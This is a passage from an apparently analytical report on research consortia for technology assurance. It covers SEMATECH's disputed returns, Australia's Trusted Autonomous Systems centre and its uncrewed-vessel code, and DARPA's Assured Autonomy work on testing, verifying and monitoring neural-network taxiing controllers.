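Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the benefits from collaboration*, calculated the rate of return that members earned on a sample of SEMATECH projects. According to Flamm and Wang, the sample came from projects completed by April 1993, and the study did not estimate the return to society. This method is useful for finding out whether particular projects paid off, but it is less suited to judging the consortium as a whole, because a sample of finished projects can miss the money spent on abandoned plans.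 Such studies are rare. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, attribute this to a belief among consortium managers and members that an evaluation would be cumbersome and lack rigour.

GAO relied on the members' own accounts of their returns. Six said in 1992 that they were breaking even or doing better, and AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had reached that point for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic had not received the returns they expected. Three others gave examples of benefits but no overall answer, and Micron did not reply. Some of the examples were specific, such as NCR's statement that it had introduced new technology 9 to 12 months sooner. However, most of these companies wanted Congress to renew the grant, so they had little reason to play down the benefits.

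SEMATECH itself claimed much more. In *SEMATECH’s collaborative model*, published in Silicon Semiconductor, a SEMATECH strategist put members' annual return at 540%. Readers would need to see how SEMATECH calculated this figure before relying on it.

Evidence on whether companies outside the consortium benefited is mixed. The ten non-members that GAO interviewed had generally benefited only slightly, if at all, although half thought SEMATECH was making the US industry at least moderately more competitive. Flamm and Wang describe John Horrigan's doctoral study of how share prices moved after SEMATECH's technical announcements. Members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while specialist chip makers such as Intel gained little. Some non-members seemed to gain too, which would suggest spillovers. Perhaps the benefits reached outsiders mainly through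 better equipment, which was only starting to become available when GAO did its interviews.

### The recovery of the US industry

US chip makers regained much of their lost market share in the 1990s, and many people in the industry give SEMATECH some of the credit. The case looks strongest for yield, the percentage of chips on a wafer that pass an electrical test. VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with reducing Japan's lead from 15 percentage points in 1986 to 9 in 1991. GAO printed the firm's figures for each year:

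| Average yield (%) | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 60 | 67 | 74 | 80 | 84 |
| Japan | 75 | 79 | 81 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Japan's lead (points) | 15 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

The timing of SEMATECH's work does not fit well with the narrowing of Japan's lead. The lead shrank most between 1987 and 1989, when SEMATECH was building its factory and had not yet settled on a programme. It did not shrink at all in 1991, when SEMATECH's work with suppliers was well under way. US companies were evidently improving their factories for other reasons as well.

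Profits raise the same problem, since they began to recover in 1988, too early for new research to have had much effect. Irwin and Klenow list other likely causes: the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had weakened Japanese competition, and memory chips, where Japan was strong, were becoming less important than microprocessors. The economist David Mowery, speaking at the symposium, added Japan's long economic downturn and the rise of chip makers in other countries, which gave US equipment companies new customers. In 1992 GAO thought it unclear how much of the change in market share SEMATECH had caused, and later research has not made it any clearer.

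Moore defended the public investment on the grounds that Intel was by then paying more tax every quarter than the government had spent on SEMATECH in total. But the comparison would hold even if SEMATECH had done nothing for Intel.

The effects on suppliers are easier to trace. Of 26 supplier executives GAO interviewed, 23 said relations with SEMATECH's members had improved since the consortium adopted guidelines for closer cooperation. Motorola had originally expected to buy most of the equipment for a new factory abroad, but later planned to use almost 80% US equipment. Intel was moving $150 million of purchases from foreign to US suppliers. Loyalty to a national effort may explain some of these decisions, but companies rarely put machines they distrust into an expensive factory.

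SEMATECH very probably helped US equipment makers and taught rival chipmakers to agree on what they needed from those suppliers. It may have saved its members some research money, but nobody has shown that it rescued the US chip industry.

### Paying without a subsidy

SEMATECH's members kept paying after federal funding ended, and they paid more than before. Flamm and Wang regard only one thing as certain about SEMATECH's value, which is that many of its members must have thought it worth the cost. These payments are also better evidence than the members' earlier statements. In 1992, ten of the 12 remaining members had indicated to GAO that they would not pay more to make up for a cut in the federal grant.

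Members' willingness to keep paying dues is limited evidence that SEMATECH succeeded. The companies that disliked the new direction had already left. Those that stayed had a working organisation, with buildings and equipment that taxpayers had helped to buy, and to justify staying they only had to believe that next year's benefits would exceed next year's dues. So we can't tell from their payments whether the first $1 billion or more was well spent, or whether anyone outside the consortium gained. Judged by whether members kept paying, SEMATECH was no longer worth the dues to Intel, Samsung and TSMC by 2015.

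The payments also raise the question of whether the subsidy was necessary. Clark McFadden, who introduced the symposium panel, doubted that SEMATECH would have formed without the government, whose involvement made companies feel they had to take part. DARPA also considered federal money critical at the start. Mowery agreed that it had been an important catalyst but asked whether eight or nine years of grants were needed, since a shorter grant or a loan might have worked as well. These are the opinions of people close to the project, but they agree that federal support was important at the start. There is little evidence that the later years of subsidy were needed.

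### Would the same approach work for AI assurance?

GAO was unsure whether another consortium could repeat SEMATECH's results. SEMATECH did its best work through suppliers its members shared, and many users of AI also share suppliers. Several aircraft makers might buy the same simulator or camera, and many companies build services on the same provider's language model. These customers could jointly ask the supplier for evidence they all need, such as a description of its training data, and a joint request would be harder to refuse. This would not help companies that train their own models, because they themselves make the part that most needs assurance.

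Working through suppliers also spared SEMATECH's members some embarrassment, because any fault they found when testing a machine was the supplier's. In an AI assurance centre, the fault may be in a member's own product. A centre that began by testing components its members buy from suppliers would avoid some of this embarrassment.

Chip makers could also measure success, because every chip either passes or fails its electrical test, and a factory that raises its yield earns more from each wafer. AI assurance has no equivalent measure. Retraining raised TaxiNet's success rate, but only in the conditions that the simulator covered, and nobody can count the accidents that a test has prevented. A better test may make a product look worse by finding failures that earlier tests missed. SEMATECH's members disagreed about what they were getting for their dues even though they could measure yield,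 and members of an assurance centre would find it harder to judge what they were getting for theirs.

SEMATECH's members were also the customers for the machines they helped to pay for. Once they agreed on a specification, the supplier knew there were buyers for a machine that met it. An assurance method, by contrast, has to satisfy a regulator or purchaser who may have had no part in developing it. Aviation is the most favourable case, because a manufacturer knows which authority must approve its aircraft and can ask what evidence that authority would accept. It is much less clear who has to be convinced about a general-purpose chatbot.

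Assurance research may also take longer than SEMATECH's. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects that were due to produce usable results within one to three years. The committee drafting aviation's standard for machine learning has been working since 2019. A centre that copied SEMATECH's timetable would tend to produce tools and would neglect the general methods that most need public money.

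## What did Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems centre produce?

Trusted Autonomous Systems, a non-profit research company based in Brisbane, developed drones, uncrewed boats and military software with Australian companies from 2018. On a smaller scale, it also worked on how to show that such machines are safe and lawful. Its main assurance products were a code of practice for uncrewed vessels and a method for managing the ethical risks of military AI.

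### The Australian model and its defence version

Australia has funded cooperative research centres since 1990. By the time the Defence Department adapted the model, the government had set up more than 215 centres over 18 selection rounds and invested over A$4.2 billion. The new version gave Defence much more control. According to the brochure *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program*, published by the department's research agency, the Defence Science and Technology Group, Defence chooses the research field before a centre exists, and every project has to serve stated goals for the armed forces. A company leads each project and generally owns the results. Defence receives a free licence to use them for research, but rival companies have no such right, so the arrangement does little to encourage spillovers to other companies.

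The first centre took over an existing Defence programme called Tyche. There was no open competition to run the centre. *Program Tyche Biennial Report 2015/16 & 2016/17* (Scholz, Bolia and colleagues, 2017) described the programme as research to "get more machines into the fight". Jason Scholz, who led that research, became the centre's chief executive. According to Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed*, the founding members were BAE Systems Australia, the defence company DefendTex, RMIT University and Defence itself.

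The centre drew up project proposals with its participants and a panel of scientific and engineering advisers. Its board then approved the projects and chose who would take part. In *Current Initiatives & Opportunities*, Scholz (2021) named the basis for selection as the Heilmeier Catechism, a former DARPA director's list of questions about what a project is trying to do, what is new in it, who would care and how to tell whether it has worked. Jim McDowell was the board's first chair. Defence's brochure does not list the other directors, so it is hard to tell how much say the companies had in choosing projects.

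The federal government contributed A$50 million. The Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2020) lists the grant, which ran from March 2018 to June 2024, at A$55 million including tax. Queensland's contribution is less certain. Defence's brochure put it at A$50 million "in cash and in-kind support", while the centre later gave A$15 million. The larger figure may consist mostly of in-kind support, but neither document has a breakdown.

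iTnews' *Defence gets its autonomous systems CRC* reported in 2017 that expected contributions from companies could bring the total to more than A$121 million. By 2021 Scholz put total commitments above A$250 million.

### How much of the work was assurance?

Most of the centre's work was building technology. Thales developed teams of underwater vehicles to clear sea mines, BAE Systems worked on ground vehicles that could operate together and evade threats, and a smaller company, Consunet, wrote software that allocates radio frequencies on a crowded battlefield. The centre also ran two "common-good" activities, one on the ethics and law of autonomous systems and the other on their assurance, which produced guidance that anyone could use.

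The centre had 14 projects in 2021. Defence Connect counted 23 in a promotional article about the centre's first six years. The number of common-good activities stayed at two.

Neither Defence nor the centre appears to have published the share of money or staff that went to assurance. Queensland funded the assurance activity, so a rough estimate can be based on the state's A$15 million. If all of it had gone to that activity, it would have been 6% of the A$250 million in commitments. The true figure was probably lower, since Queensland also helped to pay for at least one defence project. The estimate excludes the ethics and law activity, and it would be too low if Queensland paid much more than A$15 million in cash. The staff share is harder to estimate because the Queensland Government's directory entry, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*, gives only a range of 20 to 100 researchers.

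The economics of joint research would predict roughly this division of costs. Companies and the armed services paid for systems they wanted, and the Queensland government paid for guidance that everyone could use. Queensland also had a commercial interest, because the common-good work included developing test ranges in the state and attracting foreign companies that needed certification.

### Why an uncrewed boat needs an exemption

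Australian law requires a commercial vessel to have a certificate of survey, which shows that it meets construction and equipment standards, and a certificate of operation. Its master and crew need certificates of competency. The law defines crew as people "on board", so a boat with nobody on board cannot comply.

Rachel Horne, who led the centre's assurance work, explained the consequences in a *Submission to Independent Review of Domestic Commercial Vessel Safety Legislation* (Horne, 2022). Every owner of an autonomous vessel had to ask the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) for an exemption. AMSA may grant one only if it would not jeopardise safety. There was no approved alternative standard, so the owner and AMSA had to work out suitable requirements case by case. A company testing a series of prototypes might need several exemptions. The rules also covered submersible instruments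 a metre long.

The centre published its code of practice in April 2022 to fill this gap. The code is a voluntary standard that owners can use to support an application to AMSA. According to Spatial Source's *Code of practice for autonomous vehicles*, the project began with a review of similar codes, including a British one.

### What an operator has to show

The ship designer Gibbs & Cox Australia used the code for EMAPS, an uncrewed prototype 5.85 metres long that draws its power from its surroundings. Stotz, Catton and Cameron (2024), in *A Case Study in the Application of Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS)*, describe the seven steps the company had to work through:

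1. Write a concept of operations, which explains what the vessel will do and who controls it. EMAPS's software steers the boat while an operator on shore watches through cameras and can take over at any moment.
2. Assess the risks of the design by a recognised method.
3. Set up a safety management system, with procedures for normal operation and emergencies, and put it into practice.
4. Assess the crew needed. Even with nobody on board, the owner has to show how many people it takes to launch, supervise and recover the vessel, and what skills they need.
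5. Show that the vessel complies with the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. EMAPS needed special arrangements for the rule on keeping a visual lookout, among others.
6. Fill in a design record, a template that helps the owner check the vessel against those collision rules.
7. Comply with the chapters of the code that apply to the vessel.

The owner takes this evidence to AMSA. For EMAPS, the company planned to start with an exemption for sea trials, which lasts up to 14 days and requires an accredited surveyor to confirm in writing that the boat can operate safely. It would then apply for a 90-day temporary exemption, and reapply if necessary, until it had enough experience to seek a lasting exemption from survey. It would also need a certificate of operation.

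Stotz and colleagues called the centre's documents "invaluable". They found the worked examples for two other small boats most useful, because these showed which factors to check and what an acceptable answer looked like. But the written guidance did not make clear whether EMAPS needed a survey. Both the code and AMSA's guidance suggested that vessels under 12 metres could probably avoid one if they operated below 10 knots. EMAPS usually travelled at 6 knots but could reach 17, so by that limit it seemed to need a certificate. AMSA advised the company to seek an exemption anyway.

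The design risk assessment was also less useful than expected. The company used failure mode and effects analysis, a standard technique in which engineers list how each part could fail and what would follow, but it found more risks by writing the operating and emergency procedures. This is one company's experience, and the company had not yet submitted its exemption applications when it wrote the paper. The case therefore shows that the code helps an owner prepare an application, but not that AMSA will accept it.

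The largest gap was in software, and the code did not close it. Horne had pointed out that Australia's vessel standards did not deal with algorithms, that marine surveyors generally could not check them, and that a system which keeps learning may change after AMSA approves it. Stotz and colleagues still wanted standards for how autonomy software should work, for software assurance and for cyber security, as well as a process for certifying the software and the control station on shore. An owner following the seven steps has to consider what happens if a neural network fails to detect a kayak, but working out how often that will happen is the same unsolved problem as in the aircraft taxiing example.

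### Help with the collision rules, accreditation and drones

The centre hired the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash to develop separate guidance on the collision rules. Robert Dickie, who led the consultancy's safety and assurance work, told Australian Defence Magazine that the guidance would offer a range of ways to reduce risk that addressed the "spirit" of the rules, instead of a fixed set of requirements. This approach suits boats that differ widely in size and speed. It also leaves more to the judgement of the owner and of AMSA, whose decisions the project was meant to make more consistent.

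To support accreditation, the centre built the RAS Gateway, an online portal that collects regulatory information for operators, and launched a course for marine surveyors. It also studied whether a software platform could guide owners through the assurance requirements and whether simulation could supply some of the evidence. It proposed a new unit to advise companies and Defence on regulation.

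Some of this support was lobbying. Horne's submission asked the government to consider a separate law and regulator for autonomous systems, to remove very small vessels from the existing law, and to extend the exemption for defence vessels to boats that companies build and test for Defence. The case for change was reasonable because the law did not fit these boats, but some of the centre's participants stood to gain from lighter rules.

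The centre produced less for drone operators. Scholz's 2021 slides include plans to demonstrate, with the Australian and US aviation regulators, that a drone can detect and avoid other aircraft. Of the seven assurance projects listed in Horne's submission, five are specifically about vessels and none is specifically about drones. The submission concerned maritime law, so the list may understate the work on aircraft, but the code of practice has no obvious counterpart for drones.

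### A method for ethical AI in defence

The method for ethical AI came out of a 2019 workshop that Defence ran with the centre's support, attended by 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants proposed statements about ethical AI on an online platform, attached evidence for and against them, and voted. The Defence Science and Technology Group reported that 56 people used the platform and produced 84 statements. To be used as a basis for the method, a statement needed at least three pieces of evidence, at least 12 contributors, more than 80% agreement and a high enough score for the weight of its evidence.

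The organisers combined the surviving statements with advice from Defence and the centre, and grouped them under five questions:

- Who is responsible for the AI?
- How is it controlled?
- How can people trust it?
- How can they use it lawfully?
- How are its actions recorded?

The method has three tools. The first is a checklist of the main ethical issues. The second is a risk matrix that records each risk, the planned response, who is responsible for it and by when. For projects above a certain level of risk, the contractor also writes a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan explaining how it will show that its software meets Defence's legal and ethical requirements. The plan informs the legal review that international law requires before a country adopts a new weapon.

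This process was good at collecting concerns from many kinds of people, but it did not test whether the tools prevent harm. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* acknowledges that the results come from a single workshop and do not represent the government's views. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia is Lagging in its Approach to Autonomous Weapons* criticised the work for overlooking the question of whether machines should decide to kill.

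The method's use is documented most fully for Athena AI, a product of one of the centre's projects. Athena AI analyses images of a battlefield and alerts the operator to people and objects that it would be unlawful to attack, such as civilians, wounded or surrendering soldiers, and buildings with a red cross. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team developed it. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios involving hard decisions based on limited intelligence. Lawyers, ethicists and specialists in human behaviour then discussed how software could apply the laws of war to them. These discussions led to a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also kept a risk matrix and reviewed it at each project milestone.

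The developers can trace each neural network to its training data, its settings, its results on unseen footage and the requirements it had to meet. These records would help an investigator after an accident. However, they do not explain why a network classifies a given image as it does, so they do not replace the traceability that aviation engineers have lost.

Roberson and colleagues consider the process a success, but they give no figures for how often Athena AI misses a civilian or mistakes a soldier for one. All six also had ties to the project: four worked for the centre, one worked for the developer, and one took part in a university programme that the centre funded. They mention an independent evaluation of how people perform with the system, but a team from Defence, a founding member of the centre, was to carry it out. Athena AI has since won military orders, according to Defence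 Connect. The orders show demand for the product and may reflect buyers' confidence in the ethical work, but they are not evidence that the system protects civilians.

### Evaluation and the end of the grant

Defence's rules required annual reviews by Defence and an external evaluation in the centre's second-to-last year of funding. Scholz's slides mention a "successful external review" in 2021 or earlier by a team under Ian Chubb, a former chief scientist of Australia. Neither Defence nor the centre appears to have published a report from any of these reviews, so there is no public independent evaluation of the centre. The best outside evidence on its assurance work is the paper by Stotz and colleagues, which covers one boat.

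The centre did not know how widely people used its products. In an undated survey, Trusted Autonomous Systems asked operators whether they used the code and the portal and whether these helped them comply with the rules. The survey expressly did not review the quality of either.

The federal grant was due to end on 30 June 2024. Defence's scheme allowed a single extension of up to three years, but the grant record shows no later end date. The ethics and law programme at the University of Queensland ended the same month. The company dropped "Defence CRC" from its name. Glen Schafer, by then its chief executive, told Defence Connect that the assurance products were part of the centre's "legacy" and that he hoped it could keep working in the field.

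Some of the expertise moved into government. By 2024 Horne was a director at the office that regulates the safety of Defence's vessels. The office had issued guidance on autonomous boats. In *Analysis of the current regulatory landscape for autonomous and remotely operated vessels*, Horne, Grimley and colleagues (2024) wrote that all autonomous vessels under the domestic commercial law had so far relied on exemptions. The code had made it easier to apply for an exemption, but vessels still needed one.

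It is unclear whether the centre was still doing research in 2026, or who is now responsible for the code and the portal. Upkeep matters more for a code of practice than for a scientific paper, because the code cites specific laws, exemptions and forms, and an owner who follows an outdated version may prepare the wrong evidence.

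## What did DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme produce?

Australia's code of practice for uncrewed vessels left open how an owner could show that a neural network was reliable enough. DARPA had announced a programme on that problem, Assured Autonomy, in August 2017. It paid companies and universities to develop assurance methods for vehicles with learning-enabled components, whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. The programme produced software that searches for failures, and monitors that stopped or redirected a taxiing test aircraft when something went wrong. Researchers working on the same taxiing problem also proved that a very small network would keep a simulated aircraft on a runway, but the proof relies on important assumptions.

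### Continual assurance

DARPA (2017) started from the problem that testing alone takes too long. Showing that an autonomous vehicle has no more accidents than a human driver could require millions of trials over several decades. A DARPA briefing for prospective bidders cited an estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation can replace some physical trials, but DARPA thought it gave little confidence about rare, serious accidents. Existing safety standards did not solve the problem either, because they assume that a system stops learning once it enters service.

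DARPA's alternative, continual assurance, extends checking from design into operation. It depends on what the briefing calls conditional evidence, which supports a safety claim only while some condition holds. For example, tests on a dry runway support the claim that an aircraft will stay near the centreline only as long as the runway is dry. Engineers write the condition into the assurance case, and a monitor checks it while the aircraft moves. If the condition fails, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and the system has to slow down, stop or switch to another controller.

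With this approach, engineers do not have to prove that a vehicle is safe in every situation. They still have to know which conditions matter, build a monitor that can recognise them, and find a response that is safe when a condition fails.

### Tool builders and vehicle suppliers

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

- tools for designing and verifying systems with learned components
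- monitors, and learning algorithms that respect safety limits
- assurance cases that software can re-evaluate during operation
- vehicles and test problems on which to try the other three.

A company that supplied a vehicle could not also win a contract to build tools. Suppliers had to write test problems that were unclassified and free of restrictions, and to give the tool builders simulators and design models. DARPA also asked tool builders to plan for two different vehicles, so their methods would not depend on one design. These rules gave university researchers access to industrial systems and required someone other than the developer to try out each tool.

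Boeing supplied the taxiing system, Northrop Grumman an underwater vehicle, and an Army research centre a small off-road vehicle. Collins Aerospace, the University of California, Berkeley, and SGT (where Asaadi and colleagues worked) built tools for Boeing's system. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman, and HRL Laboratories worked with the Army. Galois' *Assured Learning* describes another team, of one company and four universities, which worked on training methods, automatic test generation and monitors written in Copilot, a programming language that Galois developed with NASA. The research institute SRI developed a set of methods called TrinityAI, which, according to SRI's *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, also dealt with hostile attacks and explaining a model's decisions.

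The programme was planned to run from 2018 to 2022, with 18 months of initial research, 15 months of scaling up and 15 months of refining the tools. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.7 million for fiscal 2018, $17.5 million for 2019 and a request for $25.6 million for 2020. The largest of these sums was about a quarter of SEMATECH's yearly federal grant, before allowing for inflation. HRL's contract was worth up to $12.6 million, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts. It began in May 2018 and lasted six years and four months, well beyond the programme's planned end.

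The briefing set out targets for each phase. A "dimension" in the table is one of the numbers needed to describe a system's state, such as an aircraft's position or heading.

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that the design tools can handle | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 learned components | 100 dimensions, 4–6 learned components |
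| Extra computing load from monitors | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in an assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed, compared with 10,000–100,000 at the start | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

DARPA described these figures as illustrations and asked bidders to propose their own measures. It does not appear to have published results against the figures, so it is hard to say how close the programme came to meeting them.

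### Searching for failures

Berkeley's toolkit, VerifAI, found the failures of Boeing's TaxiNet in early-morning light and at a runway crossing. A user writes a short program that describes the scenes to test, including the possible times of day, cloud types and starting positions, and how likely each is. VerifAI then picks a scene, runs it in the simulator and scores it by how far the aircraft stayed within its limit or exceeded it. With a limit of 1.5 metres, a run in which the aircraft strays at most 1.2 metres scores 0.3, and one in which it strays 2 metres scores −0.5.

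The search uses the score to identify scenes that come close to failure, then tries similar ones. Fremont and colleagues hardly needed this guidance in their first experiment, because random sampling found plenty of failures. The scores were more useful for diagnosis. Near the runway crossing they fell to about −30, which meant the aircraft had left the runway completely.

Failures of a better network are rarer and harder to find. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), which DARPA partly funded, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer looked for the smallest disturbances to the camera image that would push an aircraft off a taxiway. They trained their own small network for the taxiing task. In all 400 ordinary simulations, under four types of cloud, it brought the aircraft to within about a metre of the centreline.

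They then let a search program alter the images. If f(x) is the rudder command for image x, the program looked for a disturbance d that makes

f(x + d) − f(x)

as large as possible, or as small as possible to steer the other way, while changing no pixel by more than a limit δ. A tool for verifying neural networks solved this problem for each image. The search program then only had to choose a value of δ and a direction for each step, instead of 128 separate pixel changes. It looked for the sequence most likely to end in failure, on the assumption that small disturbances are more common than large ones.

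Pixel values ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The search found no failure with δ at 0.027, but at 0.028 the aircraft left the taxiway after 26 steps, and at 0.04 after 11. Brightness changes of less than 3% of the full range, repeated in the worst possible pattern, were therefore enough to cause a failure, even though the network had passed every ordinary test.

Real skid marks and puddles are unlikely to produce that exact pattern. The likelihoods were also assumed, so the result does not show how often such a failure would happen. Fremont and colleagues regarded failures caused by shadows or weather as more meaningful, since these could easily occur at a real airport. But Julian and colleagues traced the failures they found to an explainable weakness in the network, which engineers could try to fix.

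### Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every case within a defined set. Checking the network alone is not enough for a vehicle, because each steering command changes what the camera films next, so a small error may correct itself or grow. A proof has to cover the whole control loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, produced such a proof for the network that Julian and colleagues had trained. NASA and the National Science Foundation paid for this work, not DARPA. The main difficulty was to define the set of images to check, since nobody can list every arrangement of pixels that looks like a runway. The method had six steps:

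1. Shrink the images. The earlier study had already cut each picture from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in grey, which reduced 216,000 numbers to 128.
2. Build a stand-in for the camera. The team trained a second neural network, called a generator, on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. It produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position p, its heading error θ and two extra numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
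3. Join the generator to the network that estimates position. The combined network has only four inputs.
4. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause.
5. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
6. Mark all cells off the runway as unsafe and work backwards. A cell is safe only if every cell that can follow it is safe.

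The equations in the fifth step are

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where p′ and θ′ are the position and heading error one time step later, v is the speed (5 metres per second), Δt is the length of the step, L is the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres), and φ is the steering angle. The controller sets φ to −0.74p − 0.44θ, using the network's estimates of p and θ.

The proof showed that the aircraft would stay on the runway from any starting position if its heading error was reasonably small. If it started within 10 degrees of the right heading, it would reach a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. The method was inconclusive for aircraft that started near the edge and pointed outwards. It overestimates by design where an aircraft can go, so a cell that it fails to prove safe may still be safe.

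These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. The team left out extreme values of the two extra inputs because those values often produced distorted images. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one to see how well the generator covered the simulator's images. This check is useful but cannot prove that the generator covers everything a camera might film. The team left for later other weather and times of day, which caused many of TaxiNet's failures in Berkeley's tests. They also assumed a constant speed and simple steering.

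The network was tiny, with three hidden layers containing 32 units in all. The published layer sizes imply about 750 adjustable numbers, or parameters, while the generator that stood in for the camera had about 232,000. Boeing's full TaxiNet had 24 layers. For that larger network, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead worked out what the rest of the system requires of the network. This approach still relied on a simplified model of the aircraft's motion, and someone then has to check that the network meets those requirements.

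### Monitoring and handing over control

A neural network that estimates an aircraft's position returns an answer for any image, even one taken through a muddy lens. Several teams therefore built detectors for inputs unlike the training data. A typical detector is a separate model that learns the usual features of the training images and scores how far each new image departs from them. If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the network's answer as unreliable.

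Whether an image is familiar does not reliably indicate whether it is safe, though. A detector with a low threshold causes needless stops, but raising the threshold makes it miss real problems. It might also overlook disturbances as slight as those that Julian and colleagues found.

Run-time assurance adds a way to take control away from the network. In the usual arrangement, the network steers while a monitor checks the system against a safety limit. If the system gets too close to the limit, a switch passes control to a simpler controller, which may do no more than brake. Engineers can write the monitor, the switch and the simple controller as conventional software and check them by established methods, so they need to trust the network less.

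The monitor has to hand over control early enough for the backup controller to keep the aircraft on the runway. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline drifts sideways at about 0.9 metres per second. If the monitor reacts when the aircraft is 2 metres from the centreline, and the runway edge is 10 metres from it, the backup controller has about nine seconds before the aircraft reaches the edge. At 30 degrees, it has about three seconds.

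The monitor also needs information from outside the component it checks, which is why the separate statistical model of Asaadi and colleagues did so much better than the network's own estimates. The model used Gaussian process regression, which estimates a quantity and the uncertainty about it, and its result could trigger a handover. It supported a single claim in an assurance case. In the programme's last phase, DARPA envisaged cases with 1,000 pieces of conditional evidence, which would be far harder to maintain because errors in different monitors may have a common cause.

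Collins Aerospace demonstrated run-time assurance on Boeing's taxiing platform by giving the learned component a simulated defect and letting the monitors intervene. An aircraft on the ground can easily stop to stay safe, which is not an option in the air. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace and colleagues later flight-tested a collision-avoidance network with run-time assurance, in a study cited by *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

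### Tests on real vehicles

At the end of the first phase, DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described tests on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle.

The aircraft teams first used a simulator and then a small test aircraft, which had to follow a centreline and avoid obstacles while taxiing. The monitoring software detected obstacles and found routes around them. When the testers added noise to the camera feed or blocked it, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.

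HRL's researchers used mathematical models of the learned components in the Army's off-road vehicle to look for situations in which the components would behave unexpectedly. They confirmed in simulation that these situations led to unsafe behaviour, then moved to the real vehicle. As it followed a planned path, a learned component sorted the points measured by a laser scanner into ground and obstacles, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the model. HRL had verified that the learned component met certain mathematical properties.

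Northrop Grumman's underwater vehicle had to inspect equipment on the seafloor without a map of the area. Vanderbilt's software supported the whole process, from collecting data to training and verifying the network. DARPA reported that the vehicle needed much less time and energy than before, and could do in one mission what would normally take several. These are mainly improvements in capability, and they don't show how often the assurance software would catch a mistake.

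DARPA's account does not give the number of trials, missed hazards or false alarms for any of the three vehicles. The tests therefore show that the methods can run on real machines, but not how reliable they are. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said that important work remained before the technology could go into real use. The published simulation studies are much better evidence of failure rates.

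### What verification could do by 2026

Taxiing by camera became a standard test problem for researchers outside the programme, which is good evidence that DARPA's insistence on shareable problems worked. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) revisited the taxiing proof and added a harder problem, in which a car must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle.

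In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) improved both the image generator that stands in for the camera and the proof. The extra inputs to earlier generators had no clear physical meaning, but in the new ones they represent conditions such as lighting, so engineers know which physical conditions a guarantee covers. The new generators also reproduced images more accurately with far fewer parameters.

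For the braking problem, the researchers divided the combinations of starting distance (up to 60 metres) and speed (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. The camera images were 32 × 32 pixels. They first ran many simulations from each cell to find failures without much computation, then tried to prove the remaining cells safe by working forwards from the start and backwards from a crash.

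| Camera images and method | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. The two totals for grey images are not strictly comparable, because the earlier study did not specify its hardware.

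Physical limits explain most of the failures. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop even with full braking, according to the benchmark's equations. Nearly a third of the combinations of speed and distance leave too little room for any controller to avoid a crash.

Nearly all the undecided cells in the colour version were ones the team had not yet analysed. They estimated that finishing the analysis would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total, or 150 days on one GPU. An aircraft maker could afford that much computing. The type of network is a bigger obstacle. The colour results were for a convolutional network, which processes small patches of an image. The benchmark's original network used attention layers, which relate distant parts of the input and are much harder to verify.

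Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks on the colour problem, using about ten GPU-hours for each. They proved 120 cells safe for a convolutional network with 98,000 parameters, 55 for an attention network of similar size, and ten for the original attention network, which had 1.73 million parameters. But the original was more than twice as accurate at judging distance. A manufacturer may therefore have to choose between a network that performs better and one that it can verify.

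The guarantees still apply only to the generator's images, all of which came from a simulator. No proof connects the generator to a real camera. The braking problem, like the taxiing problem, has only two state dimensions, whereas DARPA had imagined 100 by the end of its programme. With each dimension divided into 128 slices, ten dimensions would need more than 10²¹ cells, so faster chips alone will not make 100 dimensions feasible.

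### Why the guarantees do not carry over to large models

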